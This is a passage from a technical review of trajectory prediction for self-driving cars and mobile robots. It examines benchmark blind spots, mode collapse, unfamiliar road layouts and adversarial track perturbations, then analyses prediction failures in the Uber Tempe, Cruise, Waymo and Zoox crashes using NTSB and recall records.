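MTR's collision rate more than doubled while its error in metres hardly changed, probably because people pass closer to each other in risky scenes, so an error of the same size more often sends a forecast path through somebody. The collision rate of the recorded tracks also rose, so the scenes account for part of the increase. *SafeShift* is therefore better evidence against the error measures than for the idea that predictors get less accurate in dangerous scenes. No vehicle used these forecasts to drive, and a "collision" here is only an overlap between a forecast and a recording.

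Stoler and colleagues then retrained the predictors with more weight on risky road users and a penalty for forecasts that collide with other road users. MTR's collision rate in the riskiest scenes fell from 0.100 to 0.086, but its average error (minADE) rose from 0.74 m to 0.89 m, so a team that judged predictors by minADE would have rejected the version with fewer collisions.

Tests on real crashes are beginning to appear. *From Cues to Horizons* (Ning, Bian and colleagues, 2026) uses SHRP2, a set of recordings from urban streets that includes crashes, near-crashes and safe driving. Its predictor estimates how risky each of the next few seconds will be and learns which of them matter most. Its minimum final displacement error (minFDE) at 5 s was 29.1% lower than that of existing predictors. This is a real improvement on data that include crashes, but it concerns the path of the instrumented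 car, and a safety filter needs forecasts of other road users. A lower final error also doesn't establish that the forecast would have shown the collision early enough to brake.

### Collapse onto the most likely path

Mode collapse occurs when a predictor's guesses all describe the same outcome although others are possible. minADE was supposed to prevent this by scoring only the closest guess, so that a predictor could try several outcomes without penalty. But guessing several speeds for the same manoeuvre often reduces the error more. Suppose a car goes straight on in 99 clips out of 100 and turns in one. An extra guess at another speed for going straight might cut the error by 0.2 m in each of the 99 clips, a total of 19.8 m. A guess that covers the turn might cut it by 10 m, but in only one clip, so training on minADE favours the extra speed. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues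 (2022) warn of this effect in predictors that learn their set of manoeuvres from the data.

Hugenholtz, Meszaros and colleagues (2025), in *Mode Collapse Happens*, measured how often mode collapse occurs when two vehicles' paths cross or merge. They distinguished outcomes by which vehicle goes first. At each time step, they simulated one vehicle gently accelerating and the other gently braking, then swapped the roles. If neither simulation ended in a collision, both orders were still possible, and they counted a mode collapse if either order was missing from the predictor's set of predictions.

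Only 351 of the 16,756 vehicle pairs in nuScenes, another public dataset, met the criteria for such encounters, and only 41 of those were in the validation set. On these 41, AgentFormer, a predictor that makes five joint guesses for the whole scene, left out a possible order in 69.8% of time steps. At least one guess had the true order in 89.3% of time steps. The guess rated most likely had it in 74.0%, less often than a model that simply extended each vehicle's current velocity, which got the order right in 80.6%. For two of the 41 pairs, none of AgentFormer's guesses had the true order even at the last moment when both orders were possible.

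The 69.8% figure overstates the danger somewhat, because it includes orders that were physically possible but that neither driver was likely to choose. Some omissions are also unavoidable with a fixed number of guesses, since the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of vehicles. Even an idealised predictor that knew every vehicle's route missed a possible order in 18.6% of time steps. But 69.8% is still much higher than that, and a filter that checks only the listed guesses never tests its plan against the missing order.

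In one of the 41 encounters, AgentFormer's most likely forecast had the right order for six time steps, the wrong order for two, and then the right order again. A switch like this can move a vehicle's forecast into space that an earlier forecast left empty, and the safety proof of Batkovic and colleagues requires that this never happens.

### Unfamiliar road layouts

Predictors also learn the roads on which their training data came from. Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, tested this with predictors trained on Argoverse, a dataset that covers 290 km of lanes in Pittsburgh and Miami. They bent the road ahead of each vehicle into a single turn, a double turn or a series of ripples, leaving the road behind it alone. To keep the scenes realistic, they slowed the vehicle's approach to the speed at which tyres can hold the tightest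 bend,

$$v_{\max}=\sqrt{\mu gR},$$

with friction coefficient $\mu=0.7$, gravity $g$ and bend radius $R$. A radius of 20 m, for example, allows 11.7 m/s. A search then picked, for each scene and each predictor, the bend that sent most of the forecast off the road.

On the original roads, the three predictors forecast at least one off-road point in 1% to 2% of scenes. On the altered roads, they did so in 63%, 66% and 82% of scenes. A rule-based model that follows the middle of the lane stayed at 0%, so the bends were drivable and the map contained the information needed to follow them. Bahari and colleagues also searched street maps of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico for places resembling their altered scenes, and found real roads where a predictor failed in the same way.

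The search looked for the worst bend each time, so these figures show how easily an unfamiliar road can make a forecast fail, not how often real roads do. They also measure only the forecasts, and whether an off-road forecast is dangerous depends on the geometry. If a bend brings an oncoming car across the automated car's path, but the predictor forecasts that it will continue straight into a field, the filter will wrongly treat the path as clear.

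Training on altered scenes reduced the share of scenes with off-road forecasts by about 30%. Penalising off-road forecasts also helps, but it may not make predictors less sensitive to new layouts. In *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2024), altering the roads raised the off-road score of Wayformer, a transformer-based predictor, from 0.68 to 4.16 without a penalty and from 0.28 to 1.69 with one, about a sixfold rise in both cases.

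Building road geometry into the predictor works much better. *Stay on Track* (2023) describes a wrapper that expresses positions as distances along and across the lane. The wrapper cut off-road forecasts by over 90% in Bahari and colleagues' test. *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving* (2025) repeated the test on 100 scenes from Argoverse 2. With HPTR, an existing predictor, 66% of forecast paths left the road at some point, compared with 1.0% with a new predictor guided by the road's edges.

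This largely fixes the problem for vehicles that stay on the road but does little for people who are off it. A predictor that cannot forecast a car leaving the road will also fail when a car does leave. When Stoler and colleagues added lane-based coordinates to MTR, its collision rate in the riskiest scenes fell only from 0.100 to 0.099. They suspect that the lane information didn't help with pedestrians and cyclists, who are often not in a lane.

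### Road users who don't matter

Roelofs and colleagues tested whether a predictor's forecasts depend on road users that a human driver would ignore, such as cars parked at the far end of a supermarket car park when the driver is turning right. In scenes from the Waymo dataset, five people per scene marked every road user who might influence a human driver in the automated car's position. Only 13% of road users were marked by at least one reviewer. The researchers deleted the rest and compared forecasts of the automated car's own path before and after the deletion.

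Removing the irrelevant road users changed the average error little. The minADE of one predictor, MultiPath++, rose from 0.376 m to 0.395 m. But forecasts improved in 43% of the scenes, so gains and losses partly cancelled out in that average. Ignoring direction, the change per scene averaged 0.141 m, or 37.5% of the original error, and this percentage ranged from 25% to 38% across the six predictor versions. Most scenes hardly changed, while a few changed by several metres. In one of those few, a predictor's guesses included the right turn that the car actually made before the irrelevant road users were removed, but not afterwards.

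There are several possible explanations. The predictors may have learned coincidences in the training data, or used parked cars to infer where the road was, even though they also received a map. Nearly empty scenes may also have been rare in training. A further test partly supports this last explanation. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted only as many irrelevant road users as there were relevant ones, the typical change across models was 0.051 m, compared with 0.131 m when they deleted all the irrelevant ones. Deleting the relevant ones changed forecasts by 0.145 m, so the predictors responded more to relevant road users than to an equal number of irrelevant ones.

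*Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023) objects that the reviewers judged road users one at a time, while the test removes them in groups. A row of parked cars may influence a driver even if no single car does, in which case the forecast should change when the row is removed. The objection is fair, and group influence could explain some of the changes, but it is hard to see how it would explain a lost right turn. The test's result is also only indirectly relevant to a safety filter, because it concerns the automated car's own path rather than the paths of other road users.

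Deleting random stationary road users during training made one version of MultiPath++ less sensitive, reducing the typical change from 0.226 m to 0.183 m. It also lowered the model's ordinary error. More training data helped too.

### Mistakes in the observed track

A predictor works from positions and object types estimated by perception software, so errors in those estimates carry over into its forecasts. If the software classifies a cyclist as a pedestrian, the predictor may forecast walking pace for someone moving at 5 m/s. If it classifies a person as a post, the predictor may make no forecast. If it loses track of a pedestrian behind a van and labels her as a new person when she reappears, the predictor can't use her earlier motion.

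Position errors grow with the forecast horizon. Suppose a tracker places a car 20 cm too far left at one moment and 20 cm too far right half a second later. The car appears to drift sideways at 0.8 m/s, and a predictor that extends the drift for 3 s puts it 2.6 m from its true path, which is more than half a lane width (about 1.85 m).

In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) modelled an attacker who drives near an automated car to mislead its forecasts. They searched for the most harmful changes of up to 1 m in one vehicle's observed positions. They kept its speed, acceleration and rate of change of acceleration within three standard deviations of the dataset average, so that a real car could drive the path. Across three predictors and three datasets, the attacks increased the average displacement error by 167% and the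 final displacement error by 150%. In 62.2% of cases, the forecast moved by more than half a lane in the direction the attacker intended.

When changes to the tracks were limited to 20 cm, the average error on one dataset still rose by 86%. An optimiser chose these changes, so ordinary tracking errors of the same size would usually do less damage. The attack was also less effective when it had to work for 3 s rather than for a single forecast, with only 22% of deviations on that dataset exceeding half a lane. Adding a map made one predictor more accurate and less vulnerable, but the predictor with the lowest error on normal tracks wasn't the best on altered ones.

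Zhang and colleagues also examined how planning software responded to one false forecast. A vehicle was driving straight alongside the automated car. An attack that changed the vehicle's observed path by up to 50 cm increased the average leftward error in its forecast from 0.18 m to 1.27 m, which looked like a lane change into the automated car's path. The planning software responded by commanding a deceleration of 12 m/s², which would require a tyre friction coefficient of about 1.2. This response created the danger, because a driver behind would have had very little time to react. They reproduced the attack in a simulator on Baidu Apollo 6.0, a complete automated-driving system.

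Later attacks also caused missed threats. *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao et al., 2022) used a more realistic model of how cars move, raised forecast errors by over 50%, and caused a simulated automated car to leave the road or hit other vehicles. Training on altered paths offers some protection. *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (Cao, Xu et al., 2022) reports that this training improved results on altered paths by 46%, worsened them on normal paths by 3%, and reduced severe accidents when a planner was attached.

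### Pedestrians around mobile robots

Some of these problems are worse for delivery robots and other mobile robots. Plazas and hospital corridors have no lanes to constrain a forecast, so the most effective remedy for cars is unavailable. Dai and colleagues report that large annotated datasets are still scarce for unstructured spaces. Examples of rare behaviour in these spaces must be even scarcer. Dai and colleagues also report that learned pedestrian forecasts can become physically impossible at long horizons, and that some types are prone to mode collapse.

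The older alternative is a social force model, in which a destination attracts each pedestrian and obstacles repel them. It needs no training data, but someone must set its rules by hand and adjust them for each site, and it predicts a single path without estimating its uncertainty.

Slow robots have the advantage of needing only short forecasts. A robot moving at 1 m/s that can brake at 1 m/s² stops within 1 s and half a metre, so its filter needs a forecast of little more than a second, compared with 2.8 s for the car in the kerb example. Even a crude forecast has little time to become inaccurate over such a short horizon. Trautman's cafeteria trials are more informative here than any benchmark score because they measured what the robot did among people who could react to it, although they didn't test rare behaviour.

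### From forecast error to driving

Of this evidence, only the work on adversarial paths had a planner act on the forecasts. Bahari, Roelofs, Hugenholtz and Ning, with their colleagues, measured only the forecasts, and the *SafeShift* collision rate compares forecasts with recordings. *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (2024) found 17 papers on the subject and reports that most relied on average and final displacement error.

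*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) found no strong correlation between predictors' errors on a fixed dataset and how well a simulated car drove when using them. The study tested ten predictors, from constant velocity to large neural networks, each with two different planners in dense traffic. It scored the driving on safety, average speed and smoothness.

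Forecast error measured on recordings may not reflect driving performance, partly because recorded vehicles can't react to how the car drives, as real drivers do. When Tran and colleagues measured forecast error during simulated drives, it correlated strongly with driving performance. Computing time was another reason. A slow predictor delays the plan, so an accurate but late forecast can lead to worse driving than a rough one that arrives on time.

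The study measured safety by the share of time the car spent within 1 m of another road user, rather than by crashes, because one of the planners hardly ever collided. The simulated drivers followed a motion model, which may not include the behaviour that predictors fail to forecast on real streets. Even so, the result weakens the case for choosing a safety filter's predictor by its benchmark rank.

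*Measuring What Matters* (Da, Isele and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score that combines accuracy with a measure of whether the forecast covers the directions a road user might take, and weights the two by how critical the scene is. In simulated driving based on real recordings, this score tracked the car's performance better than displacement error did. It would probably rank predictor B, whose guesses included the pedestrian stepping out, above predictor A.

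The newest proposal for rare scenes is to build predictors on large language models. Dai and colleagues argue that general knowledge of traffic rules and social conventions lets these models reason about situations missing from the driving data. Dai and colleagues also list computing delay and real-world robustness among the unsolved problems.

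## Crashes in which the forecast missed the danger

Few of the tests described so far involved a real car that relied on forecasts to drive. Crash records cover cars that did, and in three cases they describe a forecast that missed a threat. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of a bus in San Francisco. In December 2023, two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix a few minutes apart.

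The records vary in quality. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the Tempe crash using the car's own logs. The evidence on Cruise and Waymo comes from the companies' own blog posts and their recall reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Both recall reports are four pages long and list the cause of the defect as "not reported".

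In each crash, the error may lie in perception, in the forecast, or in the car's response once its software has found a conflict.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (HAR-19/03, 2019). The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system. At about 10 p.m. it was travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph) in the right-hand lane of a lit road. A 49-year-old woman was pushing her bicycle across from the left, at a place with no crosswalk. The operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, was streaming a television show on her phone. The radar first detected the pedestrian 5.6 s before impact, when she was about 107 m away. The car hit her at 17 m/s (39 mph), and she died at the scene.

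Uber's software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then gave most objects a goal. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to continue along that lane. The predictor combined the goal with the object's earlier positions (its tracking history) to generate several possible paths.

This worked badly for an object that was hard to classify. Whenever the classification changed, the predictor ignored the tracking history and treated the object as new. An "other" object had no goal, so the predictor assumed it would stay where it was. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal either, but the predictor could still forecast a crossing from her observed velocity if the software kept classifying her as a pedestrian. It never classified her as one. The NTSB's timeline shows what it did instead:

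| Time before impact | Classification | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | vehicle | no path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 s | other | stays still, out of the car's way |
| 4.2 s | vehicle | stays still, out of the car's way |
| 3.9 s | vehicle | travels along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | switches between vehicle and other | switches between staying still and travelling along the left lane |
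| 2.6 s | bicycle | stays still, out of the car's way |
| 2.5 s | bicycle | travels along the left lane |
| 1.5 s | other | stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | bicycle | travels along the car's lane, fully in its way |

The pedestrian was walking across the road the whole time, but none of these forecasts predicted this movement. 1.5 s before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right, which would have worked if she had been standing still. By 1.2 s, she had walked too far for that manoeuvre to be possible. The software still wrongly predicted a bicycle riding along the car's lane, and it recognised the emergency because of where she already was.

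A much cruder predictor, one that extended the pedestrian's velocity in a straight line, would have found the conflict in time. At 3.9 s before impact, the car was 74 m away and she had just entered the 4.1 m wide lane to its left. At an assumed walking pace of 1.5 m/s, she would enter the car's lane 2.8 s later, about a second before the car arrived.

Her behaviour wasn't rare, either. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber had trained them for this with motorised dummies. The predictor could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk, so in effect it assumed that people cross only where the law allows. The Tempe crash is therefore poor evidence that forecasts fail for lack of recorded examples.

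### When the car had to brake

Uber limited automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s² and limited the rate at which deceleration could build up, known as jerk, to 5 m/s³. The NTSB reports these limits but not the stopping distance they imply, which takes a short calculation. From 20 m/s, the brakes need $7/5=1.4$ s to reach full deceleration. In that time the car travels

$$20\times1.4-\frac{5\times1.4^3}{6}=25.7\text{ m}$$

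and slows to $20-\tfrac12\times5\times1.4^2=15.1$ m/s. Stopping from there at 7 m/s² takes another

$$\frac{15.1^2}{2\times7}=16.3\text{ m}.$$

The total is 42 m, which the car covers in 2.1 s at 20 m/s, so it had to start braking about that long before the time of impact to stop short of her within its own limits. At that moment the software still forecast a bicycle travelling along the next lane, and it detected the emergency 0.9 s later. The jerk limit accounts for much of the distance. If the car had braked at 7 m/s² immediately, it would have needed only 28.6 m, or 1.4 s at 20 m/s.

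Once the software detected the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second by design. Uber called this action suppression, and it applied whenever avoiding a collision would take more braking or jerk than the limits allowed. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator took over. The car did not alert the operator when the second began. Uber told the NTSB that it was worried false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to.

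If the hazard was still there after the one-second suppression, the car braked hard only if that could prevent the collision within the limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. Suppression began only when the car could no longer prevent a collision within the limits, and a car at 20 m/s travels another 20 m in that second. Hard braking could therefore follow only if the situation had eased in the meantime, for instance because the pedestrian had walked on. If the situation had got worse, the car would not brake hard even to reduce the force of the impact.

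In Tempe, suppression lasted from 1.2 s to 0.2 s before impact, when the alert sounded. The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 s before impact and braked 0.7 s after it.

Removing the suppression alone would not have prevented the collision. At 1.2 s before impact, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact and moving at 19.3 m/s. Under the 5 m/s³ jerk limit, the brakes would barely have reached full strength before impact, and the car would still have hit her at roughly 14 or 15 m/s. The road allowed much harder braking. Tempe police measured an average deceleration of 0.92 g (9 m/s²) for this car at this site, enough to stop it in 21 m if the brakes acted at once. With the 0.3 s brake delay from the kerb example, the car would have reached the point of impact at about 8.6 m/s, half the actual speed.

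### The braking system that Uber had switched off

The Volvo's factory-installed automatic emergency braking could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but it was inactive whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module couldn't rank conflicting commands.

During the NTSB's investigation, Volvo presented simulations of how the factory system would have responded, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's walking speed and angle. The system would have warned a driver 2.5 s before impact and started braking 1.4 s before impact. With no reaction from the driver, the simulated car slowed enough in 17 variations for her to walk out of its way, and hit her at less than 10 mph (4.5 m/s) in the other three.

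The manufacturer ran these simulations itself and assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed. The car was also travelling at about 43 mph, the top speed at which the system was meant to handle pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, in the United Kingdom, repeated the situation on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that the factory system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

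In Volvo's simulations, the factory system began braking only 0.2 s before Uber's software detected the emergency. It did much better without a much better forecast because it braked hard as soon as it detected the conflict.

### What Uber changed, and which part failed

Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018. The predictor now kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber removed action suppression and let the car brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe. It also raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. If the 7 m/s² deceleration limit stayed the same, a car travelling at 20 m/s would stop in 32 m instead of 42 m. Uber moved its radars to a different frequency, which allowed Volvo's emergency braking to stay on.

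Uber also ran the recorded sensor data through software from September 2018. It reported that the new version classified the woman as a pedestrian at 88 m, 4.5 s before the original impact, forecast her crossing, and began braking more than 4 s before that impact. The braking would have prevented the crash. The result is plausible because a straight-line forecast would have revealed the conflict early, but Uber ran the test itself, on a crash its engineers had been studying.

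There is also little evidence on how the changes affected the number of false alarms. Uber reported no increase after removing suppression, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. It had previously used suppression to handle false alarms at speeds of up to 45 mph.

It is harder to tell whether perception or the predictor was at fault. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing for Autonomous Driving* (2024) uses Tempe as an example, where the forecast was plainly wrong but it cannot be determined whether the fault lay in the predictor or in the misclassifications it received. The paper proposes rerunning a crash with one component corrected at a time. Uber's rerun doesn't do this because the new software included other changes besides those to the predictor, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

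Judging by the known rules, the old predictor could probably have forecast the crossing from her velocity if the software had steadily classified her as a pedestrian. Even with the changing labels, it could probably have done so if it had kept her earlier positions. The predictor's design still looks like the worse fault, because the sensors followed her position for more than five seconds and the predictor kept discarding those positions.

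The response also failed, as did the operator. An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 s to notice the pedestrian and start reacting. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and poor operator oversight. The agency treated the software's inability to classify the pedestrian and predict her path as a limitation that Uber should have anticipated and guarded against.

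### The bus in San Francisco

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car came up behind an articulated city bus, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint. The bus pulled out from a stop into the car's lane and then slowed to a halt. The car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph. The crash damaged the car's front fender and injured nobody.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) lists the conditions for the error. The car first had to detect both sections of the bus. The rear section then had to hide the front one completely, and within a few seconds the bus had to slow down close to the car. The predictor could then forecast that the hidden front section would keep moving forward and that the rear section would follow it.

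The rear section of the bus was in front of the car and slowing down. According to Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*, the car reacted to the predicted motion of the front section, which it could no longer see, instead of the actual motion of the rear. Predictors should usually keep track of hidden objects, such as a pedestrian behind a van, but here the car used a prediction about a hidden object in place of a measurement of a visible one. If the predictor had treated the visible part of the bus as an ordinary vehicle, it would have had the correct motion to use.

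A forecast like this can lead to a crash even if it is wrong only briefly. If a bus slows at 2 m/s² while a car behind it holds its speed, then after two seconds the gap has shrunk by 4 m and the car is closing at 4 m/s, nearly the speed of this impact. The filter in the barrier-function example made the same error when it used too high a speed for a braking cyclist.

Cruise's account suggests that the car braked late because its forecast showed no need to brake. The rear section of the bus hid the front section, as it would from any sensor that can't see through a bus, and Cruise describes no failure to detect the rear section. Cruise doesn't give the gap between the vehicles or the bus's deceleration, so readers can't calculate whether harder braking at the end would have avoided the impact.

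A software release on 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the crash, introduced the error. Cruise updated all its vehicles two days after the crash and filed the recall, covering 300 driving systems, on 3 April. It said its cars had driven over a million driverless miles with no other collision of this kind, and that in simulation the crash was extremely unlikely to recur even under very similar conditions. But most of those miles may be weak evidence about this defect, since it existed only in recent software. The bus behaved in an ordinary way, which Cruise called "reasonable and predictable", but a rare combination of positions and timing exposed the error.

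### The pickup in Phoenix

On 11 December 2023 a tow truck in Phoenix was driving straight ahead in the centre turn lane, pulling a pickup backwards. The pickup hung at an angle, so part of it stuck into the lane on the right. A Waymo car came up from behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the pickup, which was still at the same angle. Neither Waymo car had riders, both collisions were at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

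Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024) attributes the pickup's angle to the wheels on its rearmost axle, which were turned well to one side. A trailer normally straightens out after a turn, but the pickup stayed at an angle to the tow truck even on a straight road, and Waymo's software "may have incorrectly predicted the future motion of the towed vehicle".

Waymo doesn't describe the incorrect forecast. It may have been that the pickup would swing back into line behind the truck, or that it would drive off in the direction it was pointing. To use invented figures, a pickup 5.5 m long and 2 m wide takes up about 3.8 m of the road's width when towed at 20° to its direction of travel. If the forecast has it straightening out, nearly 2 m of occupied road is treated as free. If the predictor instead assumes that vehicles move along their own axis, then at 10 m/s it places the pickup 3.4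 m too far to the side after one second, which is almost a lane's width. Either error can leave a vehicle in plain view out of the forecast for a lane it occupies.

Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the wrong forecast to the "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck pulling it. Waymo describes this as a forecast error and reports no failure to detect the pickup. The company doesn't report whether or when either Waymo car braked, so the cars' response can't be judged.

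The second collision is more informative because it was not independent of the first. Both cars known to have hit this pickup ran the same software. Waymo is surely right that encounters with such a combination of vehicles are exceptionally rare, but that does not make the error rare once an encounter happens. Two human drivers would have had a fair chance of making different mistakes, or of only one making any, whereas a fleet repeats an error until someone changes the software. Waymo began updating its cars nine days later, finished on 12 January 2024, and filed the recall, covering 444 vehicles, on 16 February.

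### Learned predictors and separate safety layers

None of these records shows that a trained model made the wrong forecast. According to the NTSB, the Tempe predictor assigned goals by class and location. These seem like hand-written rules, although a trained model could have worked within them. Neither recall report identifies the type of predictor. Cruise had told VentureBeat (2020) that it used automatically labelled driving data to train models that forecast events such as a bicycle swerving into traffic. A learned predictor is therefore plausible in the bus crash, but the assumption that a hidden front section pulls the rear one along could equally have been written by hand.

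Another Cruise crash, in San Francisco in October 2023, is better documented. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), citing an investigation by the engineering consultancy Exponent, attributes the car's behaviour to a machine-learning prediction that a pedestrian would be out of the way by the time the car arrived. The pedestrian instead stopped in a traffic lane and was hit by a vehicle in the adjacent lane. The Cruise car then also struck the pedestrian and dragged them. Perception failed as well, because the tracking software could not follow the pedestrian even though the sensors still showed them. Exponent found no hardware or software fault, so the car presumably worked as designed. According to the paper, Cruise staff used terms like "insane hypothetical" to describe tracking a pedestrian through such an impact.

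Tempe is the only case in which it is clear whether the car had a separate safety layer. It had Volvo's emergency braking, which was off. Uber's own emergency logic was part of the driving system and acted only when that system's forecasts showed a conflict. Cruise and Waymo mention no separate layer in their recall reports, but their cars may still have had one. If that layer relied on the same wrong forecast, it would have approved the same plan.

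## Crashes in which a wrong forecast triggered the evasive action

On 3 June 2022, nine months before the bus crash, another driverless Cruise car in San Francisco crashed after wrongly forecasting a threat.

### A left turn in San Francisco

A Cruise robotaxi was turning left across oncoming traffic without a green arrow. An oncoming vehicle was travelling at about 40 mph (18 m/s), above the 25 mph limit, in a lane reserved for buses and right turns. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the robotaxi predicted that this vehicle would turn right, directly into the robotaxi's path. A safety feature called the "reflexive planner" braked hard to avoid a severe front-end collision, and the robotaxi stopped in the junction. The other vehicle then left the turn lane, drove straight on and hit the robotaxi's right rear side.

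The crash injured two people, according to *GM's Cruise unit recalls and revises self-driving software after crash* (Shepardson, 2022). Cruise recalled 80 vehicles, and *Cruise recalls its robotaxis after passenger injured in crash* (McFarland, 2022) described this as the first recall by any robotaxi operator.

The reflexive planner acted as a safety filter, since it monitored for danger and overrode the turn. Cruise doesn't explain how the forecast was made or whether a trained model made it.

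Cruise defended the braking by saying that the software had to choose between "two different risk scenarios" and picked the one with less potential for a serious collision, before the other driver suddenly changed direction. The police put most of the fault on that driver, who was speeding in a turn-only lane. NHTSA described a defect in the software, which could "incorrectly predict another vehicle's path or be insufficiently reactive" to a sudden change of path, according to an agency statement printed in Lincoln Daily News' *GM's Cruise recalls, revises self-driving software after crash*. NHTSA had suggested the recall, and Cruise agreed in deference to the agency, according to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022).

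The police finding is little help in judging the safety filter, because such a filter is meant partly to handle drivers who break the rules. Cruise's defence is also hard to reconcile with the software it released on 6 July. The company determined that this version, which had better forecasts, would have taken a different path and avoided the collision. If so, the robotaxi had a safe option that the old software didn't choose.

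Cruise argues that a right turn was a reasonable forecast given the vehicle's lane, but the vehicle's speed was evidence against a turn. By the tyre-grip formula from the altered-roads test, a corner with a 10 m radius allows at most 8.3 m/s. To slow to that speed from 18 m/s at 6 m/s², the driver would have had to start braking about 21 m before the corner. Cruise doesn't report how far away the vehicle was when the robotaxi braked, or whether it was slowing, so it is unclear whether the turn was still possible. A constant-velocity forecast would have had the vehicle going straight through the junction. The driver may also have intended to turn, as forecast, but swerved out of the lane because the robotaxi had stopped ahead.

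Cruise counted one such event in over 123,560 driverless left turns. With a single event, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one in 5 million to one in 22,000. The number of turns in which the reflexive planner braked would be a more useful denominator, but Cruise doesn't give it. Most left turns involve no speeding car in a turn lane, so they don't test how the feature handles one. Cruise evidently didn't find the rate reassuring at the time, because it stopped its cars from making these turns and shrank their service area until the new software was ready.

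### A driveway in Las Vegas

On 8 April 2025, an unoccupied Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. Nobody was hurt. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), which covers 270 vehicles, describes a defect that can arise when a robotaxi is travelling at over 40 mph and a car creeps out of a driveway towards its lane. The robotaxi may make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car will continue into the lane, and plan its path around that prediction. If the car then stops, the robotaxi can no longer respond in time.

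According to Zoox's public statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Amazon's Zoox recalls robotaxi for software update after Las Vegas crash*, the robotaxi predicted that the car would proceed, and it slowed and steered right. The car stopped and stayed in the shoulder lane, and the robotaxi braked hard but still hit it. Zoox doesn't explain why the robotaxi steered right. If the driveway was on the right, as the shoulder lane suggests, the robotaxi was probably steering to pass behind the car as it crossed, which took it towards the place where the car stopped.

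The statement describes the car as "quickly approaching" the robotaxi's lane, but the recall report describes it as edging forward. A fast approach would have better justified the software's forecast. The recall report is probably more reliable, because Zoox wrote it to define the defect for the regulator.

This error is more dangerous at higher speeds because a faster car has to commit earlier. With the 0.3 s delay and 6 m/s² braking of the kerb example, a car at 18 m/s needs 32 m to stop, while a car at 11 m/s (25 mph) needs 13 m and can watch the driveway for longer before it has to choose. Zoox's simulations indicated that the defect occurred only above 40 mph. Two days after the crash, the company resumed driverless operation in areas with lower maximum speeds and kept its vehicles off the faster Las Vegas routes. It finished updating the software on 17 April but doesn't describe the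 change.

### Brake, continue or swerve

The word "confident" in Zoox's account suggests that the software gave one path too much probability, and a worked example shows why that matters. A robotaxi at 18 m/s is 28 m from a driveway when a car noses out from the right. The car will either pull into the lane and block it or stop at the edge. The robotaxi has three options:

- It can brake in its lane at 6 m/s² after a 0.3 s delay.
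- It can continue at 18 m/s.
- It can swerve right to pass behind the car, braking at only 3 m/s² because the tyres are also steering. If it sees from 12 m away that the car has stopped, it then brakes at 6 m/s².

These invented figures give the following impact speeds:

| Robotaxi's action | Car pulls out | Car stops at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 7.3 m/s | no collision |
| Continue | 18 m/s | no collision |
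| Swerve right | no collision | 10.8 m/s |

Suppose the true probability that the car pulls out is $q=0.6$. A filter that checks only the most likely path uses only the first column, where swerving avoids the collision, so it makes the vehicle swerve. In four cases out of ten, the vehicle then hits a car that had stopped for it.

To compare the actions across both columns, take the square of the impact speed as a rough measure of harm, since the energy of a crash grows with the square. The expected harm is

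$$\text{brake: }53q,\qquad \text{continue: }324q,\qquad \text{swerve: }116(1-q).$$

At $q=0.6$ these come to 32, 194 and 47. Braking is the best choice, even though another action would be better for the most likely path, and it remains so until $q$ reaches 0.69. The comparison slightly understates the benefit of braking, because braking delays the robotaxi by half a second and so gives a car that keeps moving more time to clear the lane.

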